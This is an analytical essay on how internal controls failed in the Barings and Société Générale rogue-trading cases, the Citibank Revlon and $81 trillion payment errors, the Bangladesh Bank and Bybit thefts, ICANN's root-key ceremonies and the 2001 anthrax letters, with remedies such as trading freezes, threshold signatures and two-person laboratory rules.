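Barings' internal auditors had identified the problem months earlier. They examined the Singapore office from 19 July to 1 August 1994, and their report went to senior managers in London, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*. The auditors called Leeson's control of both the front and back offices an excessive concentration of power and warned of a significant risk that he could override controls, according to IIA-Australia, a professional body for internal auditors. The auditors recommended that he give up the back office.

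Leeson kept control of his own records at Barings. Confidential documents seen by The Independent describe high-level meetings from October 1994 onwards that led to no action. The auditors could only make recommendations, and the managers who could act had reasons not to. Leeson nominally reported to several of them, but none accepted responsibility for his activities in 1994. He also seemed very profitable, at one stage bringing in more than 60 per cent of the revenue from Barings' worldwide derivatives business.

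In its draft accounts for 1994, Barings reported a pre-tax profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses. Leeson's hidden losses that year were £185 million, so the bank had made only about £19 million before bonuses. Anyone who questioned his results was therefore also questioning the year's bonus pool.

Barings probably lost its independence because its managers found the losses too late. The group had about £350 million of capital at the end of 1994, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thinks it might have survived if managers had found the losses then. The losses roughly quadrupled over the next two months. According to The Independent, the Singapore exchange queried a $100 million discrepancy in account 88888 on 5 January and wrote to a senior Barings executive in Asia six days later. Leeson still went on trading for another six weeks.

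An English court later disqualified three Barings directors from running companies for four to six years. The judge faulted them for leaving Leeson in charge of both the front and back offices and never challenging his requests for money, as the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties* explains. In 2003 another judge found the auditors Deloitte & Touche negligent but put most of the blame on Barings, according to Mesure's *Court rules Deloitte was negligent in Barings collapse* (2003).

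### How Kerviel hid his trades

Société Générale had the separate offices that Barings Singapore lacked. Jérôme Kerviel worked there trading turbo warrants, which let clients bet on shares or indices with borrowed money. The bank was supposed to hedge those bets so that it risked little itself. Kerviel instead built up about €30 billion of unhedged bets on share indices in 2007, and the total reached €49 billion in January 2008. His desk was allowed a net position of at most €125 million.

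He kept the bets out of the risk figures by recording fake trades in the opposite direction. When he bought futures, for example, he entered a sale that never happened. The bank's inspectors found 947 such entries (Société Générale, *Mission Green*, 2008).

He also had to hide his profits, because such large gains would have exposed the positions behind them. On 1 March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and selling the same number at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million. The inspectors found 115 entries of this type and nine false accounting adjustments, the largest of almost €1.5 billion.

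The back office should discover a false trade when it asks the counterparty to confirm it. Kerviel therefore chose trades that nobody would confirm for some time. Some had a start date weeks ahead, and banks normally confirm such trades only a few days before they start. Others were with Click Options, a Société Générale subsidiary whose records the bank compared with its own once a month. For some trades, he left the counterparty as "pending". Before a check fell due, he cancelled the trade and entered a new one.

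He could do this because traders on his desk could create, change and delete trades in the computer system. Clark and Wilson's model would have required him to correct a trade by adding an entry. The system kept traces of cancelled trades, which the inspectors later used to reconstruct the fraud, but at the time nobody had the job of looking at them.

French rules required strict independence between the people who make trades and those who validate and settle them. The banking regulator found that Société Générale had broken this rule, in a decision published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008). The bank's trading assistants belonged to the middle office on the organisation chart, but in practice they lacked independence from the traders.

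Kerviel's assistant entered almost 15 per cent of the false trades. The bank's inspectors saw signs of collusion but could not question the assistant, and Kerviel later stood trial alone. Even if the assistant was innocent, entering trades at Kerviel's request and repeating his explanations to other departments would have made both look independently checked.

### The 74 alerts

The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not establish a link for the other ten.

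| Who handled the alert | Alerts | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk controllers | 25 | They blamed recurring data-entry problems, told Kerviel and his superiors, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Middle office, checking trade entries | 16 | They accepted Kerviel's answers without verifying them or telling their own superiors |
| Middle office and accountants, comparing trading results with the accounts | 13 | They accepted his corrections, even improbable ones, and managers who heard about the problem did not react |
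| Accountants, in other checks | 13 | They asked the middle office to explain, except in the case that exposed the fraud |
| Back office | 4 | They closed the matter once the middle office had explained or corrected the discrepancy |
| Counterparty risk staff | 2 | They passed the alert to a front-office support team, which did not try to understand Kerviel's answer |
| Staff checking brokers' fees | 1 | Kerviel himself asked why his fees were so high, and they checked only that the fees matched the invoices |

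Most of these checkers followed their procedures, which required them to resolve discrepancies but not to find out whether the trader was telling the truth. When Kerviel cancelled a false trade, the discrepancy disappeared and they had no reason to keep asking. He forged seven emails to support his explanations. He also varied his methods, so he rarely faced the same checker repeatedly.

The Commission bancaire added that the checkers were overworked, had little awareness of fraud and gave priority to clearing anomalies. They were organised by product, so nobody had an overall view, and the bank had no system to show that so many anomalies came from one trader.

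If each of the 38 other directly linked alerts had had an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing Kerviel, he would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of getting past them all. They more likely failed for a common reason, which was that almost every inquiry ended with his own explanation.

In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex also sent two letters about Kerviel's trading, one of which mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The bank's compliance staff collected his explanation, passed it to his manager to check, and heard no objection.

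### How the bank found out

In early January 2008, Kerviel changed the counterparty on eight false trades from Click Options to an outside broker. On 7 January risk staff noticed an exposure to the broker so large that they suspected a mistake. A member of the front-office support team asked Kerviel about it and later admitted that she had not understood his reply. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the team considered the problem solved.

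Société Générale's back office had sent the accountants a copy of the data on 8 January to calculate how much capital the bank needed to hold. Kerviel couldn't delete the trades from that copy, and the accountants found them a week later. The accountants were told that he had cancelled the trades, but that didn't explain why they were in the year-end figures.

Even then, the bank spent several days relying on documents that Kerviel had forged. When an accountant asked the middle office to verify the trades, staff there replied that they had received confirmations, which were Kerviel's forgeries. He then said that the real counterparty was a different firm and forged confirmation of that too. On Friday 18 January a manager suggested telephoning the firm directly, and on Saturday the bank learned that the trade did not exist.

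Société Générale discovered the full €49 billion position on Sunday and closed it over the next three days, losing €6.4 billion. Kerviel's hidden profit of €1.5 billion from 2007 reduced the loss to €4.9 billion net.

### What his managers knew

Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied to police and prosecutors. The bank's inspectors concluded that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew how large his positions were or how he hid them. But the inspectors were themselves employees of the bank, and they could not interview his former manager, who had left.

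The inspectors found that managers had tolerated some unauthorised trading. From 2004 Kerviel's manager knew that he regularly made intraday bets on share prices, which was not part of his job. In 2005 the manager found an unhedged overnight position of about €10 million and reprimanded him informally. The manager resigned in January 2007. For more than two months nobody directly supervised Kerviel, and he approved the March results of his main trading account himself.

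Jérôme Kerviel's declared earnings at Société Générale rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, when they made up 59 per cent of his desk's total. He attributed €25 million of the 2007 figure to a new strategy that inspectors estimated could have earned him about €3 million. His superiors did not ask for a detailed examination. They also accepted his excuses for not taking holidays, during which a colleague would have had to look after his positions.

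According to Mediapart, the writer of one report found the direct superior's position hard to believe, given the growing number of alerts in 2007. The evidence that managers were negligent is clearer than the evidence that they knew. Whether they knew still affects the remedy, because if they did, sending them more alerts would have achieved nothing.

The Commission bancaire reprimanded Société Générale in July 2008 and fined it €4 million. It held that senior management's ignorance of the weaknesses was no excuse. In 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data, and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but set aside the damages, because the lower court had not taken the bank's own faults into account. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles set them at €1 million after finding that the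 bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

### Giving an alert the power to stop

At Barings, Leeson controlled the back office, so the people who should have questioned him were missing. At Société Générale, many people questioned Kerviel, but he could keep trading while they waited for an answer, which he supplied himself. The regulator also found that the bank had set its trading limits rather low and treated them more as warnings than as binding limits, and that traders had often exceeded them.

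Internal auditors at both banks had pointed out weaknesses in advance. Société Générale's auditors had recommended tighter checks on confirmations and cancelled trades, but the bank was slow to make the changes because it thought Kerviel's type of business carried little risk.

A bank could bar a trader from opening new positions while a large discrepancy remains unexplained, and let the back office lift the bar only after contacting the counterparty itself. In April 2007, staff at Société Générale traced most of a €95 million discrepancy to trades that turned out to be false. Kerviel's position on futures had been about €5.5 billion at the end of March, roughly a ninth of its final size. A freeze then could have prevented most of the later growth, if nobody had accepted another forged email as proof.

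Such a rule would also stop honest traders. After the fraud, the inspectors searched the bank's trading businesses for Kerviel's techniques and for warning signs such as missed holidays and unusual profits. They examined 315 people and found nobody else who had used his techniques. Freezing someone's trading at the first warning sign would therefore be expensive. The bank could first call the counterparty directly, which costs little, and reserve the freeze for trades that the counterparty does not confirm and for traders who are repeatedly named in alerts from different departments.

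## Payments that several people approved by mistake

Société Générale's controllers checked Kerviel's trades after he made them, but banks that send money for customers usually check each payment before sending it. Adding another approver to those checks still helps little if that person relies on the same information that misled the earlier approvers.

### Three approvals for one Revlon payment

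Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal, three years before Revlon had to repay it. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, reconstructs that evening almost minute by minute.

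A few lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay every lender the interest due so far. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank. Flexcube wired every payment to outsiders by default. According to Citibank's manual, staff had to override that for the principal by entering the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL.

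Citibank's six-eye approval procedure required three people to agree to the transaction. The maker, an employee of the Indian contractor Wipro, filled in only the PRINCIPAL field. The checker, a Wipro team manager, reviewed the entry and thought it was right. The approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, replied by email, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed that filling in this one field was enough, and the field's name made that mistake easy to make.

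The emails between them reinforced the mistake. The maker wrote to the checker that the principal was going to the wash account, and the checker wrote the same to the approver. Both were describing what they intended. Comparing the emails with the entry would not have revealed the error, because the PRINCIPAL field did contain the wash account. One of the three had to check the manual, which people seldom do when they think they know the rule.

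Before releasing the payment, the checker got a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank". He expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes". The warning did not show the amount, and it would have read the same if the maker had filled in all three fields. A warning like this cannot help anyone tell a correct payment from a wrong one. If it had shown the total, the checker would have seen a sum more than a hundred times larger than he expected.

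Less than an hour later, the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million as paid. The screenshots did not show where the money had gone, and the checker saw nothing wrong because he already believed the larger sum had gone to the wash account.

The checker discovered the error himself at about nine the next morning, while routinely comparing the previous day's debits and credits. He had the same skill and took the same care as the evening before, but he was now looking at money that had actually left the bank. At first the approver blamed the software and warned colleagues that the wash account did not work. Citibank began asking the lenders for its money back at about 2.25 that afternoon, about twenty hours after sending it.

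Citibank sent each lender a notice that mentioned only interest, then a payment that matched the lender's principal and interest to the penny. Some of the recipients also noticed the discrepancy. Early on 12 August, a fund administrator emailed HPS, one of the loan managers, in surprise at the full repayment. Yet none of the ten managers who later refused to return the money called Citibank or Revlon to ask about it. They had little reason to ask, since the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

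Managers for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. The ten managers who refused represented 126 lenders and held about $500 million. New York law normally requires people to return a mistaken payment, but it makes an exception for creditors who were owed the money, did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. In 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled after a trial that the exception applied and the lenders could keep the money. On 8 September 2022, three months after Revlon filed for bankruptcy, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated his judgment and sent the case back to him. It held that the managers had notice of the mistake and that the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment.

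A simple automatic check that compared the money received with the money about to leave might have prevented the mistaken payment. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough to cover the interest, so the check would have blocked the payment even if nobody at the bank understood the three fields. It would also have blocked payments that a bank deliberately makes before a client's money arrives, and someone would have to review and release those.

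### $81 trillion instead of $280

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later. Citigroup told Lake (2025) that the error did not affect the bank or the client.

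The Financial Times traced the mistake to a little-used backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with zeros that the clerk had to delete. As with Flexcube's default, the software would do something extreme unless someone remembered to prevent it.

A third approver does not guarantee that an error will be caught. The Revlon payment also had three approvers, and all of them missed the error. The third Citigroup employee in the $81 trillion case was looking at the balances, where the extra sum stood out. That sum was also more than thirty times the bank's total assets of about $2.4 trillion, so almost any upper limit on a single entry would have blocked it before anyone had to notice.

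### Orders that looked as if Bangladesh Bank had approved them

Bangladesh's central bank keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) and sends it payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network for financial institutions. SWIFT's authentication shows that an order came from the bank's own terminals. In February 2016, intruders gained access to those terminals and sent orders that the U.S. Department of Justice calls "fraudulently authenticated". To staff at the New York Fed, the orders looked as if Bangladesh Bank's staff had approved them.

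Nobody had been asked to approve the false orders, and the intruders also kept the override hidden from the staff. According to Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, the bank's SWIFT system normally printed an acknowledgement of each message. On Friday 5 February, during the weekend in Bangladesh, a joint director found no printouts, assumed that the printer had broken down, as it had before, and left it for others to repair. The staff did not see the orders until about 12.30 the following afternoon, some two days after the intruders had begun sending them.

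The intruders asked for $951 million in 35 orders. What became of the money depended on other banks:

| Orders | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed held them back |
| 1, to Sri Lanka | $20 million | The Fed paid it, but banks further along the route queried it and the money came back |
| 4, to the Philippines | $81 million | The Fed paid them, and most of the money disappeared into casinos |

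The Fed at first rejected all 35 orders, but only because they did not name the intermediary banks. The intruders corrected the format and sent the orders again, and five went through automatically. Nobody seems to have asked why a central bank had made the same mistake in 35 orders.

Fed staff then flagged several of the remaining orders to check whether they complied with US sanctions, and on Friday they reviewed all of them by hand. The address of the Philippine bank branch contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under sanctions against Iran. Neither was connected to the theft, but the match made staff look more closely. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Das and Spicer it was a "total fluke" that the Fed did not pay the whole $951 million.

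The word "Jupiter", which helped to save $850 million, also appeared in the four Philippine payments that the Fed had already made. It didn't help to stop those payments, which totaled $81 million, because the Fed usually looked for unusual payments a day after they were requested.

Accounts differ on what saved the Sri Lankan payment. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the order misspelt "foundation" as "fundation", which prompted a Sri Lankan bank and Deutsche Bank, an intermediary, to contact Bangladesh Bank. In a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, an official at Pan Asia Bank in Sri Lanka said his bank had asked Deutsche Bank for more verification because the payment was unusually large. The sum was unusual for Pan Asia but not for the Fed in New York, which handled about $800 billion of payments a day.

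Together these refusals stopped 91 per cent of the money, largely by luck. The Fed had better evidence in its own records. Over the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank had sent it 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day, and none was for an individual. The Fed then received 35 in about four hours, mostly for individuals. It could have held such orders automatically until the client confirmed them, although its staff would then have had to deal with many unusual but genuine payments.

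Asking Bangladesh Bank to confirm the orders would have helped only if someone there had received the questions. The Fed queried 12 of the orders on Thursday and the rest on Friday, but it sent its questions through SWIFT, and the intruders had sabotaged the bank's end of the system. When the bank's staff understood what had happened, they emailed, faxed and telephoned the Fed in New York, but they used contact details that the Fed monitored only on weekdays. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders, so both sides can check an order without relying on the system that delivered it.

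The two institutions blamed each other. Fortune (2016) reports the Fed's position that its clients and SWIFT are mainly responsible for preventing unauthorised transfers, and also quotes an internal Bangladesh Bank document that calls the Fed's conduct a "major lapse". Each had apparently counted on the other's check. Only Bangladesh Bank could know which payments it wanted, but its staff were in no position to object that Thursday, and only the Fed could compare the orders with the account's history before paying.

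A panel appointed by the Bangladeshi government suspected that insiders had helped, but gave no details. The police have still not finished their investigation. They missed the deadline for their report for the hundredth time on 25 November 2026, when $66.4 million was still missing, according to the Bengali edition of bdnews24.com (2026). *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (2025) reports that a Dhaka court ordered the seizure of the full $81 million from the Philippine bank in 2025.

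### Splitting a key and signing with the pieces

The intruders in Dhaka needed only the access that the bank's terminals already had. A stronger design uses Shamir's scheme to split the signing key among several people, so that someone who takes over one person's computer still cannot sign a payment.

Suppose the secret key is 5, and any two of three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Chloe, should be able to use it. All sums keep only the remainder after division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 4, and calculates 5 + 4x for each person:

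| Person | x | 5 + 4x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 17 | 6 |

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Ana and Ben can find it by extending the line back one step from their two points. They double Ana's share and subtract Ben's, which gives 2 × 9 − 2 = 16, or 5 modulo 11. Ana alone learns nothing about the secret, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would have given her a share of 9, and she does not know the slope.

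With a threshold signature, Ana and Ben never have to put the key together on one device. Each signs with their own share, and they combine only the results. In a toy version, a signature is the key multiplied by a number that stands for the message. For message 4, the correct signature is 5 × 4 = 20, which becomes 9. Ana calculates 9 × 4 = 36, which becomes 3, and Ben calculates 2 × 4 = 8. Combining these as before gives 2 × 3 − 8 = −2, which becomes 9, so they produce the correct signature without either of them seeing the key.

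The toy version would be useless in practice because anyone who saw the message and the signature could work out the key by division. Real schemes use operations that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. In some, the participants also create their shares jointly, so no one knows the whole key even at the start.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's screens both show message 4, but the software gives them message 7 to sign. Ana's result is 9 × 7 = 63, which becomes 8, and Ben's is 2 × 7 = 14, which becomes 3. Together they produce 2 × 8 − 3 = 13, which becomes 2. This is a valid signature on message 7, since 5 × 7 = 35 also becomes 2. A valid signature therefore guarantees that two people used their shares, but not that either of them knew what they were signing.

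### What Bybit's signers saw

In February 2025 thieves used this weakness to take about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, including some 400,000 units of the currency ether. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. The wallet required multiple signatures. As with a threshold signature, k of the n signers had to approve a payment, but each signer had a complete key, and a program on the blockchain, the public ledger that records the currency, counted the valid signatures.

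The signers reviewed their transactions on a web page run by Safe, the company that made the wallet software. Safe traced the theft to a developer's compromised laptop, according to its preliminary report as summarised in CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. The thieves used the laptop to alter the code behind the page. Communications of the ACM reports that the signers then saw what looked like a routine transfer from the cold wallet to one connected to the internet.

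The transaction the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. NCC Group, a security company, points out that the thieves never attacked the signature scheme. Safe's altered page worked normally until Bybit was about to move money out of the cold wallet, so Safe's other customers had little chance of noticing anything wrong.

The approvals failed almost entirely because of one shared cause, the false page, so requiring more signatures from people who used it would hardly have helped. Tying each approval to an exact transaction would not have helped either, because the signatures were already tied to the thieves' transaction. As far as the published accounts show, the signers were honest and kept their keys, but the thieves controlled what the signers saw. Check Point Research therefore slightly misplaced the weakness when it concluded that multiple signatures are no longer a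 security guarantee if someone can compromise the signers.

Many signers of valuable transactions use a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps the key off the computer and has its own screen. The screen is meant to give signers a separate view of the transaction, but it may show a complicated one only as a long string of characters that few people can interpret. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, asking how the thieves got past this step with several signers, and whether the signers had signed blind or failed to check properly.

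Safe responded by rebuilding and reconfiguring its entire infrastructure and reopening its service in phases, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. It also said that its front-end services had not been compromised. This is hard to reconcile with the altered page, unless Safe meant that its original source code was sound and the thieves had changed only the copy that customers received. The rebuild should make the same kind of break-in harder, but signers who look only at Safe's page still depend on whoever controls it.

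Before the Bybit theft, the cryptocurrency lender Radiant Capital lost about $50 million to the same method in October 2024. Malware had infected the computers of at least three of its developers. According to the company, their screens showed normal transactions while their hardware wallets signed malicious ones, and the simulations they ran beforehand also looked normal. The wallet required 3 of 11 signatures, so the thieves didn't need the other eight signers.

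One careful signer may not be enough to prevent such a theft. Suppose a wallet needs three of five signatures, and one signer decodes each transaction on a separate computer with different software. If she sees something wrong but only declines to sign, any three of her four colleagues can still approve the transaction. Her check protects the wallet only if she warns them in time or if the rules make her signature compulsory. Making it compulsory gives her a veto, but then nobody can move money while she is ill.

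Another remedy is to treat a change to the wallet's own rules differently from a payment. Bybit's signers thought they were approving a transfer, but they were replacing the rules that controlled transfers. A wallet program could make every such change wait for a day and announce it to all the signers through another channel, while letting ordinary transfers go through at once.

A delay matters more for cryptocurrency than for bank payments. Citibank could sue lenders whose names it knew, and a bank in Sri Lanka could question a payment still in transit. Bybit had no intermediary to question its payment, because the computers that maintain a blockchain check whether signatures are valid, not whether a payment makes sense. According to NCC Group, the thieves, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus group, quickly dispersed the money.

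### Signing the internet's root key in public

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, uses its signing key more carefully, in ceremonies that the public can watch, normally four times a year. When a computer looks up a name such as example.org, digital signatures let it check that the answer is genuine. Those signatures form a chain that ends at a single key, the root key signing key. ICANN keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. At each ceremony, people use it to sign the working keys for the coming months. Verisign, a separate company, holds the working keys and uses them for everyday signatures.

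No one person can get at everything the ceremony requires. One staff member can open the safe that holds the signing device, and another can open the safe that holds the smart cards for activating it. The cards are in locked deposit boxes, and the keys belong to volunteers from outside ICANN called cryptographic officers. Each site has seven officers, and three must take part to activate the device. One officer cannot stop the signing by refusing, since five would have to refuse, but an officer who objects does so in front of witnesses and cameras.

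Like Bybit's signers, who in effect shared a screen, the officers and everyone else in the room watch the display of one laptop. To give them something to compare it with, Verisign's representative reads out a fingerprint during the ceremony, calculated from Verisign's own copy of the file of working keys it sent in advance. A fingerprint is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the fingerprint. Before the signing goes ahead, the people present check that the fingerprint they hear matches the one on the screen.

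The laptop could still display one thing and sign another if someone had tampered with its software. To guard against this, the laptop has no hard disk or network connection and starts from a removable disc whose fingerprint the participants also check. ICANN publishes the software on the disc, so outsiders can inspect it and build the same version.

The ceremony administrator follows a written script, and a witness records the time of each step and any departure from the script. ICANN streams the event and publishes the video, the annotated script and the computer logs. This record is at least as important as the quorum, because ICANN's staff control the building and the safes and could break open the boxes without the officers. They had to do something similar in February 2020, when a safe's lock failed and a locksmith drilled it open. ICANN held the ceremony a few days late and explained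 why.

The pandemic forced a larger exception two months later. The cryptographic officers could not travel, so several of them posted their box keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags, and staff used the keys while the officers watched by video. That day, the employees of one organisation held everything needed to activate the device. ICANN announced the plan beforehand and streamed the ceremony as usual. It also signed enough working keys for nine months instead of three, to avoid having to repeat the exception soon.

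A ceremony that takes hours and brings together people from several countries is practical a few times a year, but not for a bank's daily payments. Reading out a fingerprint, however, takes very little time. Before an exchange moves a large sum out of cold storage, one signer could decode the transaction on a computer that never loads the wallet maker's page and read the result to the others by phone.

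## Working alone in high-containment laboratories

Work with a dangerous microbe can go on for hours in a sealed room, whereas a payment needs approval only once, just before the money leaves. A researcher who is allowed into the room can take a flask from the refrigerator without anyone's signature. To stop that researcher from misusing it, a colleague would have to be there, or at least be watching.

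Laboratories have four biosafety levels, each adding to the precautions of the one below. At level 3, where researchers handle microbes that can kill when inhaled, such as those that cause anthrax and tuberculosis, the ventilation draws air inwards so that none drifts out. Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, adds sealed suits and two fine filters in series for all exhaust air, as the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facilities* (2010) explains.

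A second person can be there to rescue a colleague after an accident or to prevent theft and misuse. A rescuer can wait outside and only has to notice that something is wrong, but someone guarding against misuse has to understand what the colleague is doing and be willing to report it. Most laboratories that use a two-person rule adopted it for rescue, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009).

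### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After seven years the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland, had sent the letters and had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court has tested the evidence, which the Department of Justice set out in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

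Investigators traced the spores to a flask labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had prepared in 1997 and kept in a cold room among hundreds of others. His colleagues agreed that nobody could legitimately use it without his knowledge, and his two technicians could not say what it looked like. Ivins also kept the flask's log, as Leeson kept the records of his own trades. Investigators later found 14 withdrawals that Ivins had not entered, some of them by other researchers, and about 220 millilitres that the log did not account for.

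The electronic door records show how long Ivins spent in the laboratory suite in the evenings and at weekends:

| Months of 2001 | Time in the suite outside working hours |
|---|---|
| January to July | 8 h 48 min in total, about 1 h 15 min a month |
| August | 11 h 15 min |
| September | 31 h 28 min |
| October | 16 h 13 min |
| November | 6 h 20 min |
| December | 3 h 4 min |

He was alone there for more than two hours on each of the three evenings before the first letters could have been posted, and he went in on eight consecutive evenings before the second batch. The suite had equipment for growing and purifying spores, and he also had access to machines that could dry them. Researchers at the institute worked with anthrax in liquid. The Department of Justice notes that treaties forbid drying it, and that anyone seen drying it would have caused alarm.

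Ivins's hours in August, before anyone had posted a letter, were nine times his earlier average, and in September they were 25 times that average. Nobody was assigned to read the door records, just as nobody at Société Générale was assigned to read the record of Kerviel's cancelled trades. An automatic alert might have prompted a question in time, but the obvious person to ask was Ivins, and he had two explanations that a busy manager could easily have accepted. He later told investigators that he went to the laboratory to get away from a difficult home life, and on some evenings he had also checked on a colleague's mice.

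Ivins had sent spores from the same flask to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, where nobody worked alone. Staff there worked after hours on only four nights in the relevant period, always in pairs and with a different pair each night. This helped investigators rule out all 42 people who had entered the suite. The laboratory billed every minute to a contract, so it already had a commercial reason to track where its staff were.

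### What the science could not establish

The FBI had collected 1,070 samples of the anthrax strain used in the letters. Eight contained all four genetic mutations its scientists were looking for, and all eight came from Ivins's flask or from cultures derived from it. The Justice Department therefore called the flask the parent of the spores in the letters.

In February 2011 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic match was consistent with the flask being the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not explored that possibility thoroughly enough. Someone had also grown the spores in at least one further step, so they had not come directly from the flask. The committee could not determine how much time or skill it had taken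 to prepare them.

This last finding weakens the argument based on Ivins's hours, because the Justice Department had relied on microbiologists who thought two and a quarter hours could be enough to dry the spores. Estimates of the time needed for the whole preparation ranged from days to months. The FBI and the department published a response the same day, which is listed among the department's *Amerithrax Documents*. The FBI maintained that it had never relied on the science alone.

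The case against Ivins is therefore substantial but circumstantial. The Army's controls were weak whether or not he was guilty. A researcher could spend more than 30 hours in a month alone with a lethal culture and the means to process it, while keeping the record of how much he had used.

### Warnings that nobody followed up

In *Insider Threats*, a collection of case studies they edited, Bunn and Sagan describe biases that lead high-security organisations to play down the danger from their own staff. Jessica Stern and the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten wrote its chapter on the anthrax letters, and Schouten also discusses the missed warnings in *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. On his clearance forms, Ivins had put question marks beside the items on depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody asked him what he meant. His therapists had sent letters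 that should have raised concern, but officials never read them because of their "length and illegibility".

The Army had a veto over Ivins's work because it could have withdrawn his access at any time. But the people who could use that veto did not have the information they needed, or had it in a form they did not read. In their closing advice, Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that an organisation will interpret warning signs correctly.

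USAMRIID introduced a reliability programme in 2003. New employees undergo ten weeks of interviews, record checks, and medical and psychological assessments, and supervisors continue to monitor them afterwards. In July 2008 the Army revised its rules to list arrogance, suspiciousness and extreme mood swings among the traits that might disqualify someone. Yet Ivins kept his security clearance and laboratory access until 10 July 2008, according to a Washington Post report cited in FAS's *Army Issues New Regulations on "Biological Surety"* (2008). The FBI had searched his home eight months earlier.

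The institute also set up a central inventory, which nobody had required before 2001, and made two people oversee every transfer between its laboratories. The inventory proved hard to keep accurate. A full count that began in November 2008 found 9,079 vials that were not in the database, so nobody would have noticed if one had been stolen. Of the unlisted vials, 141 held select agents, the microbes and toxins that federal law controls most tightly. Many of the 9,079 contained small leftovers from scientists who had moved on.

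Even a perfect count of vials would offer little protection. The National Research Council's 2009 committee pointed out that a thief could take a trace from one vial, leaving the count unchanged, and grow a large quantity within about a day. The committee wanted laboratories to record who could reach which microbes and when, and to count vials only when shipping them.

### Should a second person be compulsory?

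The FBI's announcement about Ivins in 2008 led to calls for a compulsory two-person rule. Three official groups considered the matter the following year: the Research Council's committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), and a federal working group set up by presidential order. People at their consultations often used the same name for quite different rules:

| Version of the rule | Help after an accident | Protection against misuse |
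|---|---|---|
| One person works and another only watches, as with nuclear weapons | Immediate, but the watcher is also exposed | The most in principle, if the watcher can follow the work |
| Two people do their own work in the same room | Immediate | Some deterrence, but neither is watching closely |
| One person assists the other | Immediate | Some, during the steps that need assistance |
| One person works and another keeps in touch from outside | The partner raises the alarm and may go in | Little, unless the partner watches by camera |

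The first version met the most opposition. LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues reported in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (2009) that the directors of all the major US level 4 laboratories opposed it. The directors argued that a waiting observer would pressure a researcher to hurry, cause distraction, and face danger without a scientific reason to be there. They did want a second person for handling monkeys, climbing ladders, moving heavy objects and training newcomers, but they preferred cameras for security.

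These directors knew the work very well, but they would also have had to find the staff to follow the rule. They cited their consensus and general research on human error but no measurements of accidents under either system. Several people usually work near each other during the day, so, as LeDuc and colleagues acknowledged, the extra burden would fall mainly on evenings, weekends and holidays, which is also when Ivins was alone.

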